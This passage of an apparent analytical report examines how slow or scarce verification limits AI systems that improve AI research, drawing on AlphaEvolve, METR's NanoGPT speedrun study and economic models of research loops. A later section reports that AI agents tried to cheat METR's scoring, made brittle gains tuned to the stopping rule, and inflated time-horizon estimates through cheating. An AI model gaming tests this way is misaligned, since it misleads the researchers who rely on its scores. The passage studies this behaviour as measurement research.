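Estimates of how people spend their working time give similar or lower limits. In research on the performance of computer systems, *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) puts algorithm design at 21.5 per cent of the effort and evaluation at 20.1 per cent. If AI did both instantly and nothing else changed, the research would go about 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the effort includes defining the problem and building the framework for testing solutions, which is also part of checking. For commercial software, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026)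 puts writing and testing code at 25 to 35 per cent of the work, so automating those steps would make the work at most 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts it with Gustafson's law of 1988, which assumes that people use extra processors, or agents, to do more work in the same time. A laboratory could also generate new candidates while it checks old ones, but it would still finish them only as fast as its slowest stage allows. If one team generates a candidate every 3 hours and another needs 40 hours to check each one, about 13 candidates arrive for every one checked.

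Software companies already report such backlogs. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, but review time rose by 91 per cent, and measures of how quickly and reliably whole organisations delivered software did not improve. These are a vendor's figures, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in ways besides their AI use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as the company produced more code, and that its employees had far more new ideas than they could pursue.

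### Errors when good ideas are rare

A fast check can still leave most of the verification undone when few of the proposed changes are good. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 10 are real improvements, and a check passes 90 per cent of the good changes and 5 per cent of the bad ones. It will pass 9 good changes and about 50 of the 990 bad ones, so only about 15 per cent of the changes that pass are improvements.

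Proposing more changes doesn't improve this mix. If the agents propose 10,000 changes of the same quality, about 90 good ones and 500 bad ones pass, so 15 per cent of those that pass are still good. The queue for the next, more expensive check is ten times as long. If the laboratory can run only 60 of those checks, it finds about 9 improvements in either case.

Let *b* be the share of candidates that are good, *s* the share of good ones that pass and *f* the share of bad ones that pass. The share of good candidates among those that pass is then

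*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When good ideas are rare, a laboratory gains much more from rejecting more of the bad ones than from accepting more of the good ones. In the example, passing every good change would raise the share of accepted changes that are improvements from 15 to only 17 per cent, while passing just 0.5 per cent of the bad changes would raise it to 65 per cent. Proposing better changes helps about as much. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates were good, 67 per cent of those that passed the original check would be improvements.

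Bad changes that pass the checking step can cancel out the good ones. If each good change makes training 1 per cent more efficient and each bad one makes it 0.2 per cent less efficient, about five bad changes cancel out one good one. A laboratory that adopts everything that passed ends up worse off than when it started if the bad changes outnumber the good by more than that. Later research then builds on the mistakes.

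A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates but its mistakes are independent, about 8 good changes and 2 or 3 bad ones remain. If it passes every bad change that the first check passed, all 50 bad changes remain. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give this as a reason for caution about using AI to check AI's work. Systems with the same blind spots can agree on a wrong answer, which creates false confidence.

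Some checking errors are unavoidable in principle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies programs that propose changes to themselves and a check that must always give an answer on each proposal. If the proposals can be any program, including ones that refer to the check, no such check can be guaranteed to accept every real improvement and reject every other change. Hiding the check from the proposer doesn't help. The guarantee is possible if the evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite. Laboratories already work within such limits, so the theorem is not a practical obstacle for them. But the guarantee covers only the score that the check measures, not whether that score is valid.

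### The wait before an improvement returns

Checking can also take a long time without taking much work. A team can do other things during a two-month training run, but it cannot build on the result until the run ends. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research automation may speed up progress less than tests of AI systems suggest, partly because it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

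If each cycle of research makes a technology 1.3 times as good and a cycle takes six months, the technology becomes 1.7 times as good in a year. With two-month cycles, six cycles fit into the year instead of two, and the technology becomes 4.8 times as good. To match that, a laboratory with six-month cycles would have to make its technology 2.2 times as good in every cycle.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds such a delay into a model of the research loop. The model centres on a recursive reproduction number, similar to the number epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects:

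*R*<sub>AI</sub> = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how strongly a rise in AI capability would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. *χ* (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives evaluation, integration and training to reach the next system, and *σ* (sigma) is how much harder further research becomes as capability rises. Suppose a small rise in capability would make research 3 per cent more productive but also makes further progress 2 per cent harder. If half of the benefit survives, *R*<sub>AI</sub> is 0.75. This is below the threshold of 1, which also applies to the loop strength, so the effect of an extra improvement shrinks with each cycle. If better checking lets 80 per cent survive, *R*<sub>AI</sub> is 1.2 and the effect grows with each cycle.

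The share of the benefit that is passed on, *χ*, can be high even when people take part throughout, if they evaluate and adopt results efficiently, and low in a fully automatic system if most of its results fail evaluation. It therefore doesn't measure how autonomous the AI is. The share may also fall as agents produce more, because reviewers and experiments can't keep up.

In Burtsev's model, *R*<sub>AI</sub> does not depend on the length of the delay, so a longer delay slows a loop that is above the threshold but never pushes it below. The delay matters most when other research is very fast, because an extra improvement can then grow by at most a factor of *R*<sub>AI</sub> per delay. With *R*<sub>AI</sub> at 1.3, that limit is 1.7-fold growth per year for a six-month delay and 4.8-fold for a two-month delay. If research is slow enough that its difficulty rises only about 2.7-fold a year,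 the model gives 1.20-fold and 1.28-fold growth, so a laboratory that has not yet sped up the rest of its work would gain little from faster checks.

A group of laboratories can be above the threshold of 1 even if each laboratory alone is below it. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Together they reach 1.1. In the model, advances take longer to spread between competitors, who must reproduce them first. Burtsev assumes a delay of about four months for closed laboratories with fast internal cycles and a year for competing international blocs. He notes that no direct measurements yet constrain *a*, *χ* or *σ*, so the model is more useful for showing which quantities to measure than for dating any acceleration.

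### When AI speeds up only the easily checked part

Even quick and accurate checks don't keep a loop going if they cover only part of the work. The earlier example of a growth spurt, in which AI helped with only one of the two parts of a training run, illustrates a model by Cunningham and colleagues. If *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two parts, the overall efficiency *A* follows from

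1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>

AI helps researchers improve only *A*<sub>2</sub>. According to the paper, AI should help most where results are easy to check, so *A*<sub>2</sub> can stand for the easily checked part. The table shows what happens when both parts start out using the same amount of compute and the efficiency of the easily checked part then triples repeatedly. Efficiencies are relative to their starting values.

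| Efficiency of the easily checked part | Overall efficiency | Gain from the latest tripling | Easily checked part's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 20% | 10% |
| 27 | 1.93 | 7% | 4% |
| 81 | 1.98 | 2% | 1% |

The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with compute in place of hours. The last column shows how strong the loop remains. When the easily checked part uses a share *s* of the compute, making it one per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by *s* per cent. The benefit to AI capability, and so to the next round of research, is also multiplied by *s*.

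Growth in overall efficiency accelerates only while

*φ*<sub>2</sub> + *qs* − (1 − *s*) > 1

The first term, *φ*<sub>2</sub>, is the direct effect of past improvements in the easily checked part on new ones. The second is the effect through better AI, where *q* is the percentage by which work on that part speeds up when overall efficiency rises by one per cent. The last term accounts for the fall in *s* as the part improves. With *φ*<sub>2</sub> at 0.5 and *q* at 3, the left side starts at 1.5, so growth accelerates. But the left side drops to 1 once the easily checked part is about 1.7 times as efficient as at the start, when overall efficiency has risen by only a quarter. After that, progress continues but slows down. An observer who measured the loop during the first months would see a real acceleration and could easily expect it to last.

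As *A*<sub>2</sub> improves, improving *A*<sub>1</sub> becomes more valuable. Doubling *A*<sub>1</sub> would make the whole process 1.3 times as efficient at the start and 1.9 times as efficient after *A*<sub>2</sub> has tripled three times. A stall therefore gives a laboratory a strong reason to move people and chips to the work that is hard to check, although it doesn't make that work easier.

The loop can also keep going while its benefits stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. AI could therefore keep getting better at programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms, where answers are easy to check, while its usefulness elsewhere grows slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, but narrow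 progress could lead to gains in other areas, for example if an AI system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

### How long a check takes and how many a laboratory can run

Slow checks and scarce checks affect a compounding loop differently. Suppose every large experiment takes six months, but a laboratory can run as many at once as it likes. A better model generates more and better changes, and the laboratory tests them all at the same time. Each cycle can then bring a larger gain than the last, so progress can accelerate even with only two cycles a year. But the delay rules out infinite growth in a finite time, because only a limited number of cycles fit into any period.

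Suppose a laboratory can never run more than 100 large experiments a year and has no substitute for them. Each tests one change, and 10 of them confirm an improvement. If AI proposes ten times as many changes of the same quality, the laboratory still finds 10 improvements a year. If AI also gets better at choosing what to test, that number can rise, but not above 100. Once it reaches 100, progress can speed up only if the improvements are larger, and larger improvements usually get harder to find.

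The checking step weakens the loop by reducing *m*, the response of research effort to AI capability. In the 100-hour cycle, making generation one per cent faster initially made the whole cycle about 0.6 per cent faster. After the 20-fold speed-up, it makes the cycle only 0.07 per cent faster. If checking stays fixed while generation keeps improving, this effect falls towards zero, and the loop strength falls with it. A laboratory could therefore pass the threshold with mediocre agents and drop below it once they become excellent.

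A fixed checking resource stops the loop only if the laboratory cannot do without it. Small experiments might replace some of the large ones, or revenue from better models might pay for more large ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers two ways the loop might weaken: people might be unable to scale up feedback and evaluation fast enough at the required quality, or the resources needed to sustain self-improvement might grow explosively. The paper describes the dynamics as poorly understood and does not predict which will happen.

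### The case for verification as the new scarcity

The economist Christian Catalini expects checking to become the main limit on progress far beyond AI laboratories. In the model he and his colleagues propose, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as compute and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. As a result, there is a growing set of tasks that agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. Catalini and his colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products were chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, whose results a person can judge in seconds.

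The supply of competent checkers might even shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and companies that automate junior jobs train fewer future experts. Companies also have a reason to use unchecked work, because they keep the profits while others bear part of the risk. These results follow from the model's assumption that human limits hold down the speed of checking. The model doesn't measure how fast the cost of checking is falling.

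In a separate essay, *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, Catalini compares combinations of distant ideas to lottery tickets. If one combination in 1,000 is worth a million dollars and nobody can tell which, each is worth $1,000 on average. If developing one costs more than that, none is worth pursuing. Checking identifies the valuable combination so that people can build on it. He argues that the effort this takes depends more on the field than on the idea. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, mathematicians could build on the result because they could check the proof. A business strategy or a claim at the edge of science might take years to check.

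*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) finds that people have generally built fewer self-improvement loops in fields where results are harder to verify, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between difficulty and number of loops. The paper concludes that verification rather than capability determines which fields self-improvement can enter, but a correlation across fields doesn't establish that. Programming and mathematics are easy to check, but AI companies also have plenty of training data for them and good reasons to work on them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reaches the similar but more cautious conclusion that systems reliably improve their own results when an external signal guides them, but people still have to judge open-ended research.

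The argument is less clear for AI research itself. Catalini calls it "instantly benchmarked, self-grading" and places it among the fields where progress will be fastest. That description fits making a program run faster, but testing whether a change that helped a small model will help a large one can take months and a great deal of compute.

Nathan Lambert gives this difference more weight in *Lossy self-improvement*, an article in his AI research newsletter, Interconnects. He accepts that models are improving their own development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test text, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A lower error doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Another is that adding agents has limited benefit,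 because a researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 300 or 400. The final bottleneck is then the intuition of the few best researchers and the time experiments take. Lambert adds that people will keep deciding which projects get scarce chips.

A loop can still compound when part of each gain is lost. If a gain's effect would have tripled over the next cycle but half of the result is lost, the effect still grows 1.5-fold. Lambert's conclusion requires the losses to grow as laboratories add agents and compute, which he expects. In Burtsev's terms, *χ* would have to fall as research speeds up. Whether it does is an empirical question that depends partly on whether checking also improves.

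### Whether the bottleneck can shrink

A reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Another asked whether researchers could eventually turn much of their work into tasks that are easy to check. If AI also made checking four times as fast, the 100-hour cycle would take 13 hours instead of 43, and the laboratory would work almost eight times as fast as at the start. If half of the checking could not be sped up, the laboratory could never work more than five times as fast as at the start. The long-run limit depends on the part that nobody can speed up, which may be much smaller than the part that is slow today.

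Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot website. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the automatic check adds to human review. But the figure doesn't measure how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged. Anthropic also suggests that organisations may get better at finding and removing bottlenecks, which would make Amdahl's law a weaker guide to their future speed. Catalini allows for one large exception to his argument. If simulations became realistic enough to replace slow real-world tests, the cost of checking would become the cost of compute.

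*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It tracks 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

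This company got past its bottleneck within months, mostly by changing who did the checking. Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review therefore looks less essential than it would have in an Amdahl calculation from early 2025. Programmers still disagree about whether to go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the obstacle to faster development and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has taken the first position to its limit by forbidding human review in its instructions to agents.

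He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are coarse. The measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and they come from a single company that gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools. They also concern ordinary software, where a fault often causes trouble soon after release. A change to a training method can pass every code review and help a small model but harm a large one, and nobody will know until someone trains the large model.

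## Research loops with cheap, automatic checks

Some parts of AI research don't have this delay. If someone rewrites a program that multiplies matrices on a chip, a computer can run both versions and measure which is faster. Nobody has to judge the result, so a system can try thousands of versions. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works this way, and Google has used it on the infrastructure that trains its own AI models.

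### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the system in detail. A person first supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks one of the better programs from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
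2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to particular lines of the program.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It stores the program and its score in the database, where later rounds can build on it.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, in which the language model supplies variation and the evaluation function determines fitness. The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two models, the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with better language models. Recursive self-improvement requires this, because otherwise a better Gemini would not make the next round of the search more productive.

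The checks use much less compute than training a frontier model, but they can still use a lot. FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company, needed a check that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, because it went through millions of candidate programs. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so its users can spend about 100 hours of computing on each one. At that rate, checking 1,000 candidates takes 100,000 hours. To save compute, users can set easier tests that a candidate must pass first. If a one-hour test eliminated 90 per cent of the candidates, the same search would take 11,000 hours. Long checks also delay the next generation of programs, unless the system can split each check across many machines.

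A search can use approximate scores if a more rigorous check follows. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a smaller upper bound on the exponent *ω*, where multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*^*ω* steps for large *n*. Scoring each candidate takes about five hours on one GPU, and the arithmetic introduces small rounding errors. Only the result that the researchers want to claim needs a slower, exact calculation. After the search, a separate program recalculates the best result with exact fractions so that rounding can't produce a false record.

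A check that takes little compute to run may still take a lot of work to write. Google DeepMind reports in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that it set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the system for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. That work still depends on human judgement, though one well-written evaluation function can score thousands of candidates. AlphaEvolve can't be used where somebody has to carry out the experiments by hand.

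### What Google's AI research gained

AlphaEvolve's most direct contribution to its own development was a faster kernel for training Gemini. The kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into blocks, and the best split depends on the chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve received no description of the hardware and relied on measured running times, yet it found better splits than human experts had. The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent.

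The 23 per cent speedup saved only 1 per cent of total training time because the kernel was a small part of training. A kernel that is 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so this one accounted for only about 5 per cent of the total. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that, so further work on this kernel would soon have stopped being worthwhile, however good AlphaEvolve was at it.

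Google DeepMind reports three other improvements to its infrastructure. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve made one implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel used in many language models, up to 32.5 per cent faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming version of Google's AI chip, and engineers verified that the circuit still worked correctly. These are the company's own figures from 2025, and AlphaEvolve may have found more improvements since, with newer models.

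The gains are valuable at Google's scale but small compared with the usual pace of AI progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it rises by 1 per cent about every three days, and a year's progress would take about 110 improvements as large as the one to Gemini's training time. If Google's computing resources tripled each year, as the supply of AI chips roughly has, they would grow by 0.7 per cent in a little over two days. Only the part of the recovered compute that Google uses for AI research contributes to further AI progress.

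The 1 per cent saving raises research effort in the next round by only 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, according to the rough calibration described earlier. AlphaEvolve did feed back into its own development, but these gains alone are far too small to sustain an acceleration.

The time it saves engineers might matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta that reduces the work from weeks to hours. It made most of the tested versions of one kernel 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Engineers can spend the saved time on problems that have no automatic check. Whether this speeds up research depends on how much of their time kernels used to take.

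### Large gains on a test and small ones at the frontier

Anthropic tests its models on a similar task, making the code that trains an AI model run faster. A skilled human takes four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic's model made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and a newer one made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

These results don't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. If someone can make code four times as fast in a working day, the original code leaves a lot of room for improvement, and an agent can make very large gains with well-known techniques. One of the largest speed-ups in AlgoTune, a collection of optimisation problems, was 142-fold, which the agent achieved by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a fast mathematical library. Laboratories have usually already made such improvements in the code they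 depend on. The human baseline also doesn't show how much faster an expert could make the code in a month.

For a harder test, METR turned to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed error on test text as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, so most of the easy improvements are gone. In an earlier note, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April 2026.

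In its July 2026 study of the speedrun, METR (2026) proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure includes the cost of running the agent and its experiments, which a comparison over a fixed number of hours leaves out.

To estimate what human contributors can achieve per dollar, METR interviewed two of the most active ones. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 per cent faster, and much of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records, and corrected its estimates because they tended to be too low. Both methods suggested about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, that is the roughly $2,500 per 1 per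 cent mentioned earlier. The true cost could be higher, because the estimate leaves out some of the time contributors spent thinking and the research behind ideas they borrowed.

METR then gave six models the record-holding code from March 2026, access to 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 each. The two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent faster, roughly as much as one or two human contributions. At METR's estimated price for human work, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4 per cent.

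The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, as the table shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Some features of the study make the agents look worse than they are. The agents ran experiments wastefully, and experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs, though METR doesn't expect cheaper experiments to change the final speed-up much. The starting code also included work by other agents, which left less for new ones to find. Training on NanoGPT would make the agents look better, but the companies don't disclose whether they train their models on it. METR tested only agents working alone, so the results don't show how much the same models would help an experienced contributor.

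### Why the gains run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for results like these. Improvements are like apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach all the apples. Let *c* be the share of apples within the robot's reach, *x* and *y* the amounts spent on people and robots, and *u* and *v* the rates at which they find apples. The share of apples left on the tree is

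*c* × *e*^(−*ux* − *vy*) + (1 − *c*) × *e*^(−*ux*)

The first term is the share of apples left on the lower branches, which both the robot and people can pick, and the second is the share left higher up, which only people can reach. Suppose 40 of 100 apples are low. For each $1,000 spent, the robot picks half of the remaining low apples, while a person picks 10 per cent of all the remaining apples.

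| Budget | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 30 | 19 |
| $3,000 | 35 | 27 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 65 |

The robot's expenditure horizon is just under $5,000. The table also shows why a laboratory can't double its gains by running an agent twice. The first $2,000 spent on the robot brings in 30 apples, but the next $2,000 brings in only 7 or 8 more, because the second run searches branches that the first has mostly cleared. The best plan here is to spend about $1,900 on the robot and the rest on people. Each new model then produces a one-time jump in progress, and human work continues afterward at its former proportional rate.

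In practice, progress may look smoother than this. Companies release new models often, agents also help people with their own work, and each human discovery can create new small problems for agents to solve. For example, Muon, a method of updating a model during training, reduced NanoGPT's training time by 21 per cent, but somebody still had to choose good settings for it. This model of progress leaves out the new problems that discoveries create.

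The evidence that Cunningham and Shetty collect mostly fits their model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model in test runs of about five minutes on one GPU. In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these changes, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. The agents' contributions to NanoGPT were also modest, such as replacing slow loops with faster library calls for a gain of about 1.2 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, very loosely, that what agents could find in well-studied code in March 2026 was worth between a week and a month of professional work.

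Which apples are low depends on the agent, and newer agents can reach higher ones. In the METR study, GPT-5 achieved no real speed-up, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent from the same starting code. For the loop to keep accelerating, each generation of models has to find improvements that help the next generation more than the previous one helped it. Suppose picking the first 40 apples leads to a model that can reach 20 more, those 20 lead to a model that can reach another 10, and so on. The loop then never gets past 80 apples. It continues to the top only if enough apples are just beyond each model's reach. We can't tell from the apple model how the apples are distributed.

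Some components also have a natural limit, which can end a period of rapid improvement. If a kernel takes up 5 per cent of training time and can at most double in speed, reaching that limit cuts training time by only 2.5 per cent, and a 23 per cent speed-up already achieves almost two fifths of that saving. Training as a whole shows no sign of a comparable limit, since algorithms now reach GPT-2's level with 700 times less compute than in 2019. But many of those gains came from new ideas about how models learn, which are harder to check than the speed of a kernel.

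### How a cheap check goes wrong

Choosing the best score from many attempts tends to favour lucky measurements. NanoGPT takes less than two minutes to train, but the time varies from run to run. Suppose an agent tries 650 changes that have no effect, and each timing has a random error of about 0.3 per cent. The best change will typically look almost 1 per cent faster, which is as large as GPT-5.5's real gain. Repeating each measurement eight times reduces the typical error by almost two thirds. METR asked its agents to do this for promising changes, and it later ran each claimed improvement at least 40 more times. The raw results had overstated progress, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were entirely noise.

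Repeating a test doesn't help if the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge whether AI systems have solved real programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The share is probably lower across the whole benchmark, but the audit shows that low scores can result from broken tests as well as hard problems. A research loop that relied on such tests would throw away good work, and a model trained on them could learn the peculiarities of the tests instead of better programming.

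An agent can also raise its score without doing what the test's designers wanted. On early versions of METR's NanoGPT task, agents tried to cheat, so METR moved the timer and the scoring into files the agents couldn't change. Even then, some gains depended on the exact error at which the competition stops the clock. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have rejected the ones behind those gains as too brittle. The maintainer judged about 60 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's worth keeping. That leaves speed-ups of about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, and much of that came from adjustments to settings that may not help other models.

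Cheating by AI systems makes it harder to measure their capabilities as well as their contributions to research. METR's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. METR usually bases these times on people who succeeded at the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scores the model's attempts to cheat. A forecaster who used the higher figure would see an enormous jump in capability, but most of that jump might be the result of cheating.

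The more candidates a system searches, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw in the check. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gets a top score this way. A search through 100 candidates has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one, while a search through 5,000 is almost certain to. If the system keeps only the highest score, it will choose the flawed result over real improvements. A laboratory that buys more agents therefore also needs a better check, or at least a second check that the agents can't influence.

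### From a better score to better research

For such a loop to improve AI research, the score has to remain a reliable measure of real improvement even after thousands of attempts to raise it. The improvements also have to affect a part of research that uses a lot of time or compute. Google's faster kernel met the first requirement because it reduced Gemini's training time, but the kernel was too small a part of training to make much difference. A laboratory could optimise many kernels and still be held back by the design of its models or the quality of its data.

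A 1 per cent saving helps research only if the laboratory puts it towards research, such as running more experiments or training a better model. The better model then has to find improvements that its predecessor missed. Laboratories could test this by giving each new model the code that the previous one finished optimising. If the new model soon found further gains, and those gains also shortened the training of large models, the loop would be doing more than raising its own score. METR's results are encouraging on the first point, since newer models found improvements where older ones had failed, but the gains were small and each model was run only once.

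An improvement found on a small model must also work on a large one, as Muon did. It began as an idea for NanoGPT, which has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and developers later used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion. But people invented Muon, and a two-minute training run could not have shown that it would work on a model thousands of times larger.

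## Research loops that wait on costly experiments and human judgement

Other results of AI research take much longer to check than the speed of a kernel. The benefits of a new architecture, the overall design of a neural network, may appear only in a model that costs millions of dollars to train. A research direction can look sensible for months before researchers discover that it yields nothing useful. A finding can also be correct but unimportant, and usually only specialists can tell.

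Expert judgement is noisy as well as slow, because specialists often disagree about the quality of research. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and that a rerun of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

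### Improvements that appear only at scale

Ho and colleagues estimate that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain. They took a small modern model, replaced components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together improved training efficiency less than tenfold.

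The team found much larger gains when it compared architectures at different sizes. LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time, were the standard design for language models before the transformer arrived in 2017. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend continues, the gap would be 352-fold at the compute that notable models used in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a later change in how developers divide compute between bigger models and more data account for 88 per cent of the progress the team could reconstruct, measured in doublings.

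The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The two changes still accounted for most of the progress when the team varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25 per cent. But the reconstruction reaches a total of only 3,360-fold, and the experiments did not cover better training data or models that reason at length before answering. Even if the exact figures are wrong, the result matters for checking, because a company that tested the transformer only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement but missed how large it would become in larger models.

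Suppose companies train the same improved transformer with more compute each year and invent nothing new. Their algorithms would seem to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but would stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The yearly gain over LSTMs would end when compute stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which capability *C* depends on algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T* like this:

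*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Above 10, the elasticity *k*, which measures how capability responds to better algorithms, drops to zero, and so does the loop strength. Automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but their laboratory would have to buy more chips to benefit from them.

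Companies might find algorithms that depend less on scale if they had to. Cunningham and colleagues note that universities already look to some extent for methods that make better use of small training runs, and that a laboratory short of compute could not validate an algorithm that needs a lot of it. Checking would also get easier in one respect if the largest model stopped growing, because a method that works at full size this year wouldn't have to be tested again at ten times the size next year.

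### Whether thinking can replace compute

Critics of a software-only explosion argue that the fixed number of chips for experiments would hold research back even if AI did all the thinking. How much this compute bottleneck matters depends on whether compute and thinking are substitutes or complements. Inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as oil can for gas in heating a building. They are complements if a shortage of one limits how much the other helps, as when a bakery has spare ovens but no flour.

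Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent research effort *F* with a production function that allows for both:

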